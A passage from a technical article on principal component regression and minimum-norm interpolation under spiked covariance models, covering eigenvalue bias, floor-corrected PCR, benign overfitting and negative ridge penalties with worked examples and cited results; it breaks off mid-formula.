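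All the corrections rely on the samples being independent. Fan and Wang's model is meant partly for asset returns, which arrive in time order, but they assume no dependence over time for simplicity. Suppose the hidden cause is Gaussian and its values k samples apart have correlation 0.8^k. The variance of |z|²/n then rises by a factor of (1 + 0.8²)/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 4.6, so 100 such samples give about as precise an estimate of the spike's size as 22 independent ones. The standard error is 30%, compared with 14% for 100 independent samples.

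If the noise is also correlated over time, the corrected values are wrong. The tail's part of the Gram matrix is then close to the floor times the matrix of correlations between samples, instead of a multiple of the identity. With a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive samples and the same pattern of decay, the eigenvalues of that correlation matrix run from about 1/3 to 3. In Example B, noise alone would produce sample eigenvalues from about 330 to 3,000. Their average is still 1,000, so floor subtraction would turn the largest into an apparent spike of nearly 2,000. One can check for this by averaging the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix separately for samples one step apart, two steps apart, and so on. If the samples are independent, all these averages should be close to zero.

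## Predicting with the leading components

PCR divides by the sample eigenvalues, so their upward bias shrinks its predictions. For the spike of 1,000 in Example B, PCR halves the coefficient on the spike. Dividing by a smaller number corrects nearly all of this shrinkage, even though the sample eigenvector is still 45 degrees from the true one.

### How the floor shrinks a coefficient

Suppose there is one spike and β = bu, so that the outcome depends only on the coordinate along the spike. PCR with one component gives β̂ = (c₁/λ₁)v. Without noise in the outcomes, c₁ = λ₁vᵀβ = λ₁b√χ, so the part of c₁v that lies along u is λ₁χb. If the floor is level, λ₁ is about ℓ + a and χ is about ℓ/(ℓ + a), which makes λ₁χb about ℓb. Dividing this by ℓ would give the true coefficient b. PCR divides by ℓ + a instead and gets

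bℓ/(ℓ + a).

In Example B, PCR keeps 8% of the coefficient when the spike is 100, 50% when it is 1,000 and 91% when it is 10,000. If the three spikes occurred together, PCR would also distort their relative importance, and multiplying all the coefficients by the same number would not fix that.

Changing the number of components doesn't help much. Without outcome noise, PCR with k components projects β onto the k leading sample eigenvectors, so the fitted coefficient along u is b times their total overlap with u. Zhao calculates this total when all n components are kept:

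ℓ/(ℓ + (γ − 1)τ).

For the spike of 100 in Example B, the leading component alone gives 0.081, and the other 99 components raise the total to 0.091. The other components matter more in Example A, where they raise the total from 0.625 to 0.75.

Zhao also proves a lower bound on PCR's risk for any number of components. PCR gives each component a weight of either 1/λᵢ or zero, so it can never undo more shrinkage than the full inverse of the Gram matrix does. That inverse still contains the floor. If the lowest eigenvalue of the tail's Gram matrix is a − δ and the sample variance along the spike is s, PCR leaves at least

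((a − δ)/(s + a − δ))²

of the predictable variance unexplained. For a spike of 1,000 in Example B, a − δ is about 937 and the bound is 23%.

### Subtracting the floor

Dicker and Foster (2013), in *One-shot learning and big data with n = 2*, corrected this shrinkage in a model with one hidden cause, very few samples and a great many variables. Their argument is easiest to follow with two samples. Let f₁ and f₂ be the values of the hidden cause in the two samples, and let g be its average contribution to the variance of a variable. When p is large, the 2 by 2 matrix of inner products has eigenvalues close to

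pg(f₁² + f₂²) + pτ and pτ.

The smaller eigenvalue consists entirely of the noise floor, so subtracting it from the larger one leaves only the part due to the hidden cause. Dicker and Foster therefore divide by this difference. They prove that, for any fixed n of at least nine, the corrected method's prediction error tends to zero as p grows and the outcome noise shrinks, while PCR's error does not.

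They tested this on data with 5,000 variables, where the outcome had a variance of 64.1, including 0.1 of noise that no method can predict. The entries are mean squared prediction errors over 1,000 data sets:

| Samples | PCR | Corrected PCR | True direction known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.96 | 2.02 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 6.12 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
| 9 | 1.23 | 0.138 | 0.128 |
| 20 | 0.315 | 0.123 | 0.119 |

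The corrected method does better with 9 samples than PCR does with 20. With 9 samples, its error falls from 0.36 with 500 variables to 0.14 with 5,000, because the spike in this model grows in proportion to the number of variables. With two samples, the expected squared error is infinite for both the corrected method and the one given the true direction. The hidden cause is sometimes close to zero in both samples, and both methods can then divide by a very small number and make extreme predictions. Their average errors of 2.02 and 1.03 are therefore unreliable.

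The smallest eigenvalue is a good estimate of the floor only if the bulk is narrow. In Example A it is about 1, and subtracting it from 13.5 leaves 12.5, still far above the spike of 9. Zhao's de-floored PCR instead subtracts the average of the nonzero eigenvalues that the analyst doesn't keep, and allows several spikes and an uneven tail. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The data are Gaussian, there are far fewer spikes than samples, and the largest spike is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest.
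- The spikes and the floor are of similar size.
- The floor is level, which requires the effective number of tail directions, m, to be far above n and every tail eigenvalue to be far below the floor.
- Nearly all the predictable variance comes from the spike directions, and it is far larger than σ²h/n, where h is the number of spikes.

Under these assumptions, the risk of de-floored PCR divided by the risk of PCR with the best number of components tends to zero. For a flat tail, with E the predictable variance and κ the smallest spike divided by the floor, the risk of de-floored PCR is at most a constant times

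σ²h/n + (E + σ²h/n)/(γκ²).

The first term is the usual error from estimating h coefficients with n samples. The second is the error from tail directions that are mixed into the sample eigenvectors and that the correction magnifies along with the signal. For the spike of 1,000 in Example B, 1/(γκ²) is only 0.001.

This added error can be small even when the floor is high, because the floor depends on the sum of the tail eigenvalues and the added error depends on the sum of their squares. Replacing the 100,000 directions of variance 1 with 1,000 directions of variance 100 would leave the floor at 1,000 but make the added error about a hundred times larger.

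De-floored PCR is also a form of ridge regression with a negative penalty. Among coefficient vectors built from the kept eigenvectors, it minimises the average squared training error *minus* *a* times the squared length. Without that restriction, the method would be unstable. A noise component in Example B with a sample eigenvalue of 1,005 would have a corrected eigenvalue of 5, so its weight would rise 200-fold and it would add 0.4σ² to the risk. Zhao therefore rejects any choice in which the correction removes more than 90% of the smallest kept eigenvalue. This rule can also reject real spikes, such as the spike of 100 in Example B, which would fail the test in about half of all data sets.

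Zhao's main simulation has six spikes between 0.8 and 1.8 and an uneven tail with a floor of 1. The sample size n ranges from 45 to 180, and the number of tail directions grows like n^1.5, from about 300 to 2,400. The spikes account for one unit of predictable variance, and the tail for a few hundredths more. PCR uses whichever number of components from 0 to 12 has the lowest true risk, while de-floored PCR uses six components and a floor estimated from the same samples. De-floored PCR's risk, averaged over 64 data sets, is lower than PCR's by 0.0575 at n = 45 and by 0.1754 at n = 180.

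Knowing the number of spikes is an advantage, so Zhao also ran a simulation with three spikes and chose both methods' settings on a separate validation sample of size n. De-floored PCR's risk was lower by 0.136 at n = 45 and by 0.203 at n = 180. The selected correction was, on average, between 1.01 and 1.07 times the true floor.

The advantage disappears when the floor is far smaller than the spike, because there is little to correct. The correction also does not help when the spike is undetectable. In a simulation with p/n near 1.25 and a spike below the threshold, both methods predicted about as badly as ignoring the spike.

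### The best denominator for one spike

When the bulk is as wide as in Example A, subtracting its average is no longer exactly right. The best denominator follows from ordinary regression on one variable. Call x₀ᵀv the score of a new sample. With β = bu, the covariance between the score and the predictable part of the outcome is βᵀΣv = bℓ√χ, and the variance of the score is ℓ²/ρ, as in the previous section. The best slope is the ratio of the two:

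b√χ · ρ/ℓ.

PCR's slope is c₁/ρ = b√χ, so the best slope is c₁/ℓ, where ℓ is the population spike. Zhao gets the same result by minimising the risk directly.

The share of predictable variance that remains unexplained is one minus the squared correlation between the score and the true coordinate along the spike. That comes to 1 − χρ/ℓ, or

γτ²/(ℓ − τ)².

This equals 1 at the detection threshold, where the sample eigenvector is useless for prediction, and falls quickly as the spike rises above the threshold. It reaches 10% when the spike is τ(1 + √(10γ)), which is 7.3 in Example A and 101 in Example B.

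If the analyst divides by some other number d, the unexplained share is

γτ²/(ℓ − τ)² + (1 − γτ²/(ℓ − τ)²)(1 − ℓ/d)².

The first term comes from the error in the eigenvector and the second from the error in the denominator. The table gives the limiting values when β lies entirely along the spike:

| Example and spike | PCR | Floor subtracted | Divided by ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 9 | 16.7% | 6.5% | 6.25% |
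| B, 100 | 85% | 11% | 10% |
| B, 1,000 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B, 10,000 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In Example A with b = 1, the predictable variance is 9. PCR leaves 1.5 of this unexplained, and the best denominator leaves 0.5625. Zhao's simulations with 100 samples, γ = 4 and spikes from 3.2 to 12 agree well with these formulas.

The table omits the effect of outcome noise, which disappears in the limit but adds about σ²ℓ²/(nd²) to the risk for finite n. This term is σ²/n for the best denominator and less for PCR, whose shrinkage also reduces the noise, but the difference is small. With 100 samples in Example A, PCR would have the lower risk only if the predictable variance were below about 5% of the noise variance.

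An uneven tail doesn't change the best denominator, because Dey and Lee's formula ℓ²/ρ for the variance of new samples along v still holds. The harmonic-mean estimate from the previous section is therefore a natural choice. But an uneven tail does make the eigenvector less accurate. In Example A with the uneven two-level tail used earlier, predicting with the best denominator leaves 21% unexplained, and PCR leaves 32%.

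With a level floor, the 14% sampling error in a spike's estimated size mostly cancels in the correction. If the 100 samples happen to vary 14% more than usual along the spike, c₁ is larger too, so the correction should divide by the variance in those samples rather than the population value. Subtracting the floor from the sample eigenvalue gives the variance in those samples.

### Why a poor eigenvector can predict well

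For the spike of 100 in Example B, the sample eigenvector v is 73.5 degrees from the true direction, yet corrected PCR explains 90% of the predictable variance. This is because v consists mostly of tail directions, which contribute little variance in new samples. The score of a new sample has a variance of about 9, of which the spike contributes 0.081 × 100 = 8.1 and the tail about 0.9.

Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings*, simulated 100 training samples from three groups, with 5,000 variables, and found that new samples' scores fell much closer to zero than the training samples' scores. The estimated ratios of new to training scores were 0.465 for the first component and 0.329 for the second. An analyst who assigned new samples to groups by comparing their scores with the training scores could easily misclassify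 them.

They prove that this ratio tends to ℓ/ρ when the tail is flat, and Dey and Lee later found the same value for uneven tails. Multiplying the new scores by ρ/ℓ and using PCR's original slope gives the same predictions as dividing c₁ by ℓ. *Adjusting systematic bias in high dimensional principal component scores* (2017) also treats the bias in the scores as systematic and estimates factors to correct it.

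Another remedy is to estimate the slope from samples that weren't used in the PCA. The variance of their scores isn't inflated, so ordinary least squares gives the right slope without correction. But the eigenvector is less accurate because the PCA uses fewer samples. If half the samples in Example A go to the PCA, γ doubles for that step and the unexplained share becomes 12.5%. That is better than PCR's 16.7% but twice the share left by the best denominator. For the spike of 100 in Example B, splitting the samples leaves 20% unexplained, compared with PCR's 85%.

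Estimating the leading components accurately does little for prediction if β lies mostly outside their span. In the earlier example with 100,000 dimensions, a spike of 10,000 and equal coefficients along every eigenvector, the spike accounts for only 9% of the predictable variance, so even a perfect estimate of its direction and coefficient would leave the other 91% unexplained.

### How many components to keep

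PCA computes its directions without using the outcomes, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether the high-variance directions are the useful ones. In Green and Romanov's account, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey thought it reasonable to discard low-variance components because "nature can be tricky, but not downright mean." Ian Jolliffe strongly disagreed and gave real examples in which low-variance components mattered, citing Hotelling in support.

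In Green and Romanov's time-series example, the sign of the correlation between consecutive values determines whether the leading components predict the outcome. Each sample is a stretch of a time series with variance 1, and the outcome depends on the sum of its values. If the correlation is 0.7, the sum lies along the direction of greatest variance, which has an eigenvalue of about 5.7, but if it is −0.7, the sum lies along the direction of least variance, which has an eigenvalue of about 0.18. An analyst can find out which case applies only by knowing the data or testing on new samples.

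Even if Mosteller and Tukey are right about the population, the best number of *sample* components is not obvious. Green and Romanov take one spike with β entirely along it and a flat tail with τ = 1. They find that PCR should keep one component, some of them or all of them, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Here the SNR is the predictable variance divided by the noise variance, ℓ|β|²/σ². (The paper elsewhere uses |β|²/σ², but its rule agrees with its risk formulas only if the factor ℓ is included.) The rule is to keep the leading component and every other one whose sample eigenvalue is above

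ℓ(ℓ − 1 + γ)/(SNR + ℓ − 1).

Each extra component recovers a little more of β but also adds noise in proportion to 1/λᵢ. Components with larger eigenvalues are therefore worth adding first, and more components are worth including when the outcomes are less noisy. In Example A, where the bulk runs from 1 to 9, the cutoff is 12 at an SNR of 1, so the rule keeps only the leading component. At an SNR of 10 the cutoff falls to 6 and the rule keeps about 20 components. At an SNR of 100 the cutoff falls to 1 and the rule keeps all 100.

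This rule minimises the squared length of β̂ − β and also the error in predicting the noise-free outcomes of the training samples. It does not minimise the error on new samples. For that, Green and Romanov show that the part of the risk due to missing signal is

|β|²(B + (ℓ − 1)B²),

where B is the share of u's squared length outside the kept components. Errors along the spike now count more heavily, which favours keeping more components. They find the best number numerically. For Example A with |β| = 1, the limiting formulas give these values:

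| SNR | Components kept by the rule | Best number for new samples | Risk with one | Risk with best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 9 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| 10 | about 20 | about 86 | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.50 | 0.78 |

At an SNR of 10, the 20 components chosen by the rule have a risk of 1.29 on new samples, so using the rule for prediction achieves only about half of the possible improvement. In all three rows, a single component with the right denominator does better still, with a limiting risk of 0.56. Extra components help PCR partly because they offset some of the shrinkage, and correcting the denominator does this more directly. In a broad bulk, neither method gives every component its ideal weight. Zhao notes that this weight depends on the component's position in the spectrum and its overlap with the spike.

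The bulk components help even though each one has almost no overlap with the spike. In Example A, the 99 bulk components together hold 12.5% of u's squared length. They can also help with a spike too small to detect. If the spike in Example A were 2, the leading eigenvector would contain no information about it, but all 100 components together would hold 40% of its direction's squared length, compared with 25% for a direction of variance 1. Green and Romanov therefore warn against discarding every component that looks like noise before a regression.

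In Example B the number of components matters far less. With a spike of 100 and no outcome noise, using all 100 components instead of one reduces PCR's unexplained share only from about 85% to 83%, while dividing by the right number reduces it to 10%.

If β is equally likely to point in any direction, the rule simplifies to keeping the components with eigenvalues above γσ²/|β|², which minimises all three kinds of PCR error at once. The opposite case is a model with many variables and a moderate number of strong hidden causes. When Green and Romanov simulated this with 400 samples and 20 hidden causes, the best number of components was exactly 20 once there were enough variables.

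### Strong factors

Most theory in favour of PCR concerns data like those in the last simulation, where the floor is small compared with the spikes. Zhao's review places Bing and co-authors (2021) in this group. They study a factor model in which the analyst chooses the number of components from the data, and the noise in the variables is small relative to the factors' eigenvalues. Hucker and Wahl (2023) compare PCR on sample components with PCR on population components, under a condition on the effective rank. When the condition fails, they interpret the upward bias of the eigenvalues as regularisation that arises from the data themselves. This regularisation is useful for directions that contain mostly noise, but harmful for a spike that predicts the outcome.

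Zheng, Lv and Lin (2017), in *Nonsparse learning with latent variables*, use component scores alongside ordinary predictors. Their model includes a few variables with their own effects and some hidden factors that combine many variables. In one application, they predict body mass index from nutrient intake and principal components of gut bacteria, which represent hidden factors. They let the sample size and the number of spikes grow, but require every spike to grow faster than the number of variables, which makes the floor negligible. Their method scales each score by its standard deviation in the training samples, which would shrink new predictions if the floor were large.

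An analyst can check whether a factor is strong enough for PCR to work without correction. If every pair of variables has correlation r, the floor divided by the spike is about (1 − r)/(nr), as shown earlier. With 100 samples and a correlation of 0.1, this ratio is 0.09, and PCR loses less than 1% of the predictable variance. With a correlation of 0.01, PCR loses 25%.

### Signal outside the leading components

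Correcting the denominators does not recover signal in the directions that PCR discards. *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for this case. The method fits PCR to one half of the samples. On the other half, it runs a form of ridge regression that penalises distance from the PCR coefficients instead of from zero. It then swaps the halves, repeats both steps and averages the two results.

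A strong penalty keeps the final coefficients close to the PCR coefficients, which is useful when those are good, while a weak penalty lets the second step use the second half of the data to recover any signal they missed. The split matters because PCR can fit the training outcomes exactly when it keeps enough components, and the second step would then have nothing left to fit on the same samples.

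Wu and colleagues derive the limiting risk for p/n above 1. The risk falls and the best penalty grows as a larger share of β's squared length lies in the signal directions. They check the formula with simulations that give both methods the true signal directions and so don't test how inaccurate eigenvectors affect the risk. In one of the simulations that do estimate the directions, with 20 signal directions containing 98% of β's squared length and p/n = 1.2, PCR's risk depended heavily on how many components it kept, while Wu and colleagues' method gave similar results with any number from 1 to 20.

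They also tested the method on five small public data sets, after expanding the variables until they outnumbered the samples. Calibrated PCR had a lower root-mean-square error than PCR on all five. The gap was smallest on stock returns (0.31 against 0.33) and largest on the toxicity of chemicals to aquatic life (0.65 against 3.99). Calibrated PCR also had a lower error than ridge regression on all five, but by only about 2% to 6% on four of them.

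An image classification test used fewer than 500 labelled images, with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, and kept 8 components. An existing vision model represented each image as 768 to 1,536 features. With the smallest version of that model, accuracy was 86.9% for PCR, 90.2% for logistic regression on all the features and 92.9% for calibrated PCR. With the largest, the figures were 92.3%, 93.2% and 96.3%, in the same order.

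The components in this test came from all the available images, roughly 10,000, because PCA doesn't need labels. The PCA therefore had far more samples than dimensions, and poor eigenvectors were much less of a problem than they would have been with the labelled images alone. The same approach would work in Example A if the analyst had 4,000 extra samples without recorded outcomes. The analyst could run the PCA on those and estimate only the slope from the original 100. The ratio γ for the PCA would fall from 4 to 0.1, and the limiting unexplained share would fall from 6.25% to 0.16%, without correcting the denominator.

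## Predicting with all the features

An analyst can also skip PCA and use all p features. The minimum-norm interpolator does this and fits the training outcomes exactly, including their noise. It can still predict well when p is far above n, because the tail directions absorb most of the noise without harming predictions and act as an implicit ridge penalty on the spike.

### The tail as a built-in penalty

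Suppose there is one spike and the tail floor a is level, so that XXᵀ is close to ℓzzᵀ + naI. Putting this into β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives the coefficient along the spike:

uᵀβ̂ = √ℓ · zᵀy/(ℓ|z|² + na).

Ridge regression with penalty a would give the same result if the analyst could observe each sample's coordinate along the spike and used it as the only variable. The interpolator therefore keeps a fraction ℓ/(ℓ + a) of the true coefficient. Hastie and colleagues trace the idea that noise in the features acts like a ridge penalty to Webb (1994) and Bishop (1995).

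The shrunken coefficient leaves a residual eᵢ for each training sample, and the tail coefficients have to fit it. The tail part of sample i, tᵢ, has squared length about na and is nearly orthogonal to the tail parts of the other samples. Adding (eᵢ/na)tᵢ to the tail coefficients therefore changes the prediction for sample i by about eᵢ and hardly affects the predictions for the others. In Example B, na is 100,000. If all 100 residuals have size 1, the 100 additions shift the prediction for a new sample by only about 0.03, because its tail part is nearly orthogonal to those of the training samples.

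### When fitting the noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for a general covariance matrix. They call overfitting benign if a model fits noisy outcomes perfectly and still predicts nearly as well as the true coefficients would. Their conditions use two effective ranks of the eigenvalues that remain after the k largest:

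rₖ = (ℓₖ₊₁ + ℓₖ₊₂ + …)/ℓₖ₊₁ and

Rₖ = (ℓₖ₊₁ + ℓₖ₊₂ + …)²/(ℓₖ₊₁² + ℓₖ₊₂² + …).

Both quantities appeared earlier, r₀ as the effective rank tr(Σ)/ℓ and Rₖ as m, the effective number of tail directions, here computed for a tail that begins after the k-th eigenvalue.

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. The outcome noise then adds an expected risk of

σ²(k*/n + n/R),

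up to constant factors, where R is the value of Rₖ at k = k*. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* coefficients from n samples. The second is the cost of hiding the remaining noise in the tail. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) explains why a large rank helps: the small eigenvalues are then roughly equal, so the cost spreads evenly over many directions.

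Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all tend to zero. For a few spikes and a flat tail, this requires

- a floor far below the largest spike,
- far fewer spikes than samples, and
- far more dimensions than samples.

In Example B with the spike of 10,000, fitting the noise adds about (1/100 + 1/1,000)σ² = 0.011σ² to the prediction error. In Example A, n/R₁ is about 0.25, so fitting the noise raises the error noticeably however large the spike is.

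If the covariance matrix is fixed as n grows, overfitting is benign only under narrow conditions. Bartlett and colleagues show that in infinitely many dimensions, with eigenvalues of the form k^(−α)(ln(k + 1))^(−β), it is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the dimension p is finite and grows with n. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially and every direction also has a little extra variance ε, overfitting is benign when p is far above n and pε is far below n, but not exponentially small compared with n. Such a covariance matrix is close to a spiked model, with the extra variance as the tail.

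These results concern the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean length. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can behave very differently when length is measured in other ways, such as by the sum of absolute coefficients. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends the effective-rank conditions to ridge regression on two-class labels.

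### How much of the signal survives

The 2019 theorem gives a fairly weak bound on the error from shrinking the signal. For the spike of 10,000, it is a constant times a third of the predictable variance. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, found a much tighter one, which also covers ridge regression with penalty α. If bᵢ is the true coefficient along the i-th of k spikes, the error is at most a constant times

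(predictable variance from the tail) + (a + α)²(b₁²/ℓ₁ + … + bₖ²/ℓₖ).

The noise adds at most a constant times

σ²(k/n + (sum of the squared tail eigenvalues)/(n(a + α)²)).

The chosen penalty and the built-in one appear only as the sum a + α. The theorem requires the eigenvalues of the tail's Gram matrix to lie within a constant factor of one another after adding α to each. Tsigler and Bartlett prove lower bounds of the same size under somewhat stronger assumptions.

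All the signal in the tail counts as error, because n samples span only a small part of the tail. For a single spike with coefficient b and no chosen penalty, the error is of order a²b²/ℓ. The predictable variance is b²ℓ, so the unexplained share is about (a/ℓ)², or 1% for the spike of 10,000. But with b = 1, the absolute error falls below the variance of a single tail direction only when ℓ/τ exceeds (p/n)², which is a million in Example B.

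### The exact risk with one spike

For one spike and a flat tail, a formula replaces these bounds. Without outcome noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of β onto the span of the samples. Let β = u and τ = 1, and let q be the share of u's squared length inside that span. As in the previous section, q is ℓ/(ℓ + γ − 1). The projection has a coefficient of q along the spike, so it misses 1 − q there, and it has a squared length of q(1 − q) in the tail. The signal part of the risk is therefore

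ℓ(1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = γ(γ − 1)ℓ/(ℓ − 1 + γ)².

The noise adds σ² times the average of 1/μ over the noise eigenvalues μ, and by the Marchenko–Pastur law this average is 1/(γ − 1). The total is

R = γ(γ − 1)ℓ/(ℓ − 1 + γ)² + σ²/(γ − 1).

*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) proves the general version, in which β can have any alignment with the spike. If β is orthogonal to the spike and has length one, the first term becomes 1 − 1/γ. If β is partially aligned, the signal part is a weighted average of the aligned and orthogonal cases, where the weights are the shares of β's squared length along the spike and orthogonal to it.

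In Example A, the formula gives 0.75 + σ²/3, compared with a signal error of 1.5 for PCR with one component. The predictable variance is 9, so the interpolator has lower error than always predicting zero when σ² is below about 25.

The formula describes a limit in which n tends to infinity, so it omits the cost of estimating the spike's own coefficient. Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Generalization for Least Squares Regression with Simple Spiked Covariances*, derived a correction for finite samples. When p is far above n, it comes to about

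(σ²/n)(ℓ/(ℓ + a))².

For the spike of 10,000 in Example B, the correction is 0.0083σ², eight times the σ²/(γ − 1) term in the limiting formula. It was also a significant part of the risk in their simulations with 5,000 dimensions and 50 to 200 samples. In Example A, it is too small to matter.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Li and Sonthalia use the formula to classify what happens as γ grows. They call overfitting benign if the risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. The table applies their classification to β = u and τ = 1, and adds the unexplained share of the signal:

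| Growth of the spike as γ → ∞ | Limiting risk | Their label | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ℓ | ℓ | Tempered | 100% |
| Slower than γ | Infinite | Catastrophic | 100% |
| ℓ = cγ | Infinite | Catastrophic | 1/(1 + c)² |
| Faster than γ, slower than γ² | Infinite | Catastrophic | 0 |
| ℓ = cγ² | 1/c | Tempered | 0 |
| Faster than γ² | 0 | Benign | 0 |

They find it surprising that a stronger spike can turn tempered overfitting into catastrophic overfitting. Much of the surprise comes from measuring the risk in absolute terms. With β fixed, a larger spike increases the variance of the outcome, so the error can be larger. The interpolator in the first row has learned nothing, since its risk of ℓ is the same as that of always predicting zero, yet its overfitting counts as "tempered". The overfitting in the fourth row counts as "catastrophic" even though the interpolator explains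 almost all of the signal. For example, if ℓ = γ^1.5, the signal error rises from 1.7 at γ = 10 to 8.2 at γ = 100 and 30 at γ = 1,000, while the unexplained share of the signal falls from 5.5% to 0.8% and then 0.09%.

At a fixed γ, the absolute error first rises with the spike and then falls, with a peak of γ/4 at ℓ = γ − 1. In Example B:

| Spike | Signal error | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
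| 10 | 9.8 | 98% |
| 100 | 83 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 9.8 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.0001% |

The last column is the relevant one for most prediction problems, because analysts usually judge an error against the variance of the outcome. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet (2019) measured risk this way in *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator*. They let p/n tend to infinity and the spikes grow faster than p/n, and proved that the interpolator's risk becomes negligible compared with that of always predicting zero. Their theorem requires only that a fixed fraction of β's squared length lies on the spikes, and that the outcome noise and the largest spike don't grow too fast. Risk for spikes between p/n and (p/n)² is therefore classed as vanishing in one paper and catastrophic in the other.

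Li and Sonthalia also study spikes whose added variance is p times that of a tail direction, which is roughly what a hidden cause affecting every variable produces. They conclude that overfitting is then benign if β lies along the spike. But they let n tend to infinity before γ does, which makes p far larger than (p/n)². In a real data set this requires n² to be far above p. In Example B, n² is only 10,000, and a spike of 100,000 still has a signal error of 9.8 where their simplified formula gives zero. (The unexplained share is tiny all the same.)

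### When alignment hurts

The same issue arises when Li and Sonthalia ask whether it helps for β to point along the spike. They hold β's length fixed and compare absolute risks. Alignment then lowers the risk only if the ratio of the added spike variance to the tail variance, ℓ/τ − 1, exceeds γ(γ − 2). This is the same as

ℓ > τ(γ − 1)².

Example A lies exactly on this boundary, since (4 − 1)² = 9, so the signal error is 0.75 whether β lies along the spike or at right angles to it. But the interpolator misses only 8% of the predictable variance when β is aligned, because that variance is 9, and 75% when β is orthogonal, because it is then 1. In Example B, the boundary is about a million, so alignment raises the signal error for all three spikes. For the spike of 1,000, the error rises from 1 to 250, but the unexplained share falls from 99.9% to 25%. Alignment always lowers the unexplained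 share when ℓ exceeds τ.

Li and Sonthalia compare this boundary with the detection threshold, which they put at (1 + √γ)² for the ratio of added spike variance to tail variance. At that ratio, the spike's part of the data matrix alone is as large as the noise matrix. But the noise also raises the spike's sample eigenvalue, so it leaves the bulk at a smaller ratio. The standard threshold ℓ = τ(1 + √γ) corresponds to a ratio of √γ. In Example A the ratio is 8, which is below their threshold of 9 but well above the correct value of 2, and the spike's sample eigenvalue of 13.5 is clearly outside the bulk.

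The correction lowers the value of γ at which the two boundaries cross from about 4.21 to about 2.62. Li and Sonthalia get the first value by solving γ(γ − 2) = (1 + √γ)². The corrected equation, γ(γ − 2) = √γ, gives the second, which is the square of the golden ratio. Below the crossing, alignment can lower the risk even when the spike is undetectable. With γ = 2, a spike of 2 is below the detection threshold of 2.41, yet the signal error is 0.44 for an aligned β and 0.50 for an orthogonal one. Above the crossing, alignment can raise the absolute risk even when the spike is detectable. Both cases still exist after the correction, and the risk formula is unchanged because it doesn't use the threshold.

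They also let the outcome depend differently on the two parts of each sample, with weight w₁ on the part due to the hidden cause and w₂ on the noise. They find that overfitting is then benign only if w₁ = w₂. For a very large spike and β = u, any linear method that gets the hidden cause's weight right will get the noise's weight wrong by w₁ − w₂, which leaves an error of τ(w₁ − w₂)². Their limiting risk for the interpolator is exactly this, so no linear method could do better, and the error has little to do with interpolation. A β orthogonal to u gives a risk of τw₂², so aligning β with u lowers the risk only if w₁/w₂ is between 0 and 2.

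To see whether this carries over to nonlinear models, Li and Sonthalia trained three-layer neural networks on the same kind of data and varied the angle between β and the spike. More alignment increased the test error when w₁ was 0.1 or 10 and decreased it when w₁ was 1, which matches the linear theory. But when w₁ is 10, alignment also greatly increases the variance of the outcomes, so the higher error doesn't mean that the networks explained a smaller share of that variance.

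### Positive, zero and negative penalties

A ridge penalty α changes the built-in penalty, and the best α depends on whether the built-in penalty is too weak or too strong. If β is equally likely to point in any direction and there is no spike, the built-in penalty is always too weak. Hastie and colleagues show that the best α in this case, for τ = 1, is σ²γ/|β|². Under the same conditions, PCR should discard components with eigenvalues below this same value.

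With β along a spike, the answer can be the opposite. For one spike, τ = 1 and β = u, their general formulas reduce to a function of an effective floor F, which is the positive solution of

α = F(1 − γ/(1 + F)),

taking the larger one if there are two. The limiting risk is

[ℓF²/(ℓ + F)² + σ²γ/(1 + F)²]/(1 − γ/(1 + F)²).

With α = 0, F is γ − 1 and the risk is the one given above. The formula also makes sense for negative α, as long as α stays above −(√γ − 1)². At that point the penalty cancels the smallest noise eigenvalue and the weight on its eigenvector becomes infinite. In Example A the limit is −1, and the two parts of the risk are:

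| Penalty α | Signal error | Noise cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | 0.50 | 1.38σ² |
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59σ² |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.33σ² |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.17σ² |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0.06σ² |

A negative penalty undoes some of the shrinkage but amplifies the noise. Setting the derivative of the risk to zero at α = 0 shows that no penalty is best when the predictable variance is

(ℓ + γ − 1)³/((γ − 1)³(ℓ − 1))

times the noise variance. In Example A this ratio is 8. If the outcomes are noisier than that, the best penalty is positive. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 it is about 2.4 and reduces the risk from 3.75 to 2.37, which is still worse than PCR's 1.5, because ridge regression spreads some weight over every noise component. At a ratio of 100, the best penalty is about −0.7 and reduces the risk from 0.78 to 0.60.

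When p is far above n, a negative penalty is useful even with very noisy outcomes. For the spike of 1,000 in Example B, some negative penalty is best even if the noise variance is twenty times the predictable variance. With equal signal and noise, a penalty of −800 reduces the risk from about 254 to 61, or from 25% of the predictable variance to 6%. The size of this penalty is safely below the lower edge of the bulk, at 938. Floor-corrected PCR would reduce the risk further, to about 1%, but it requires choosing the number of components.

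Tsigler and Bartlett give a general rule for a few equal spikes and a flat tail. They set the penalty to

α = −a + ξτ√γ,

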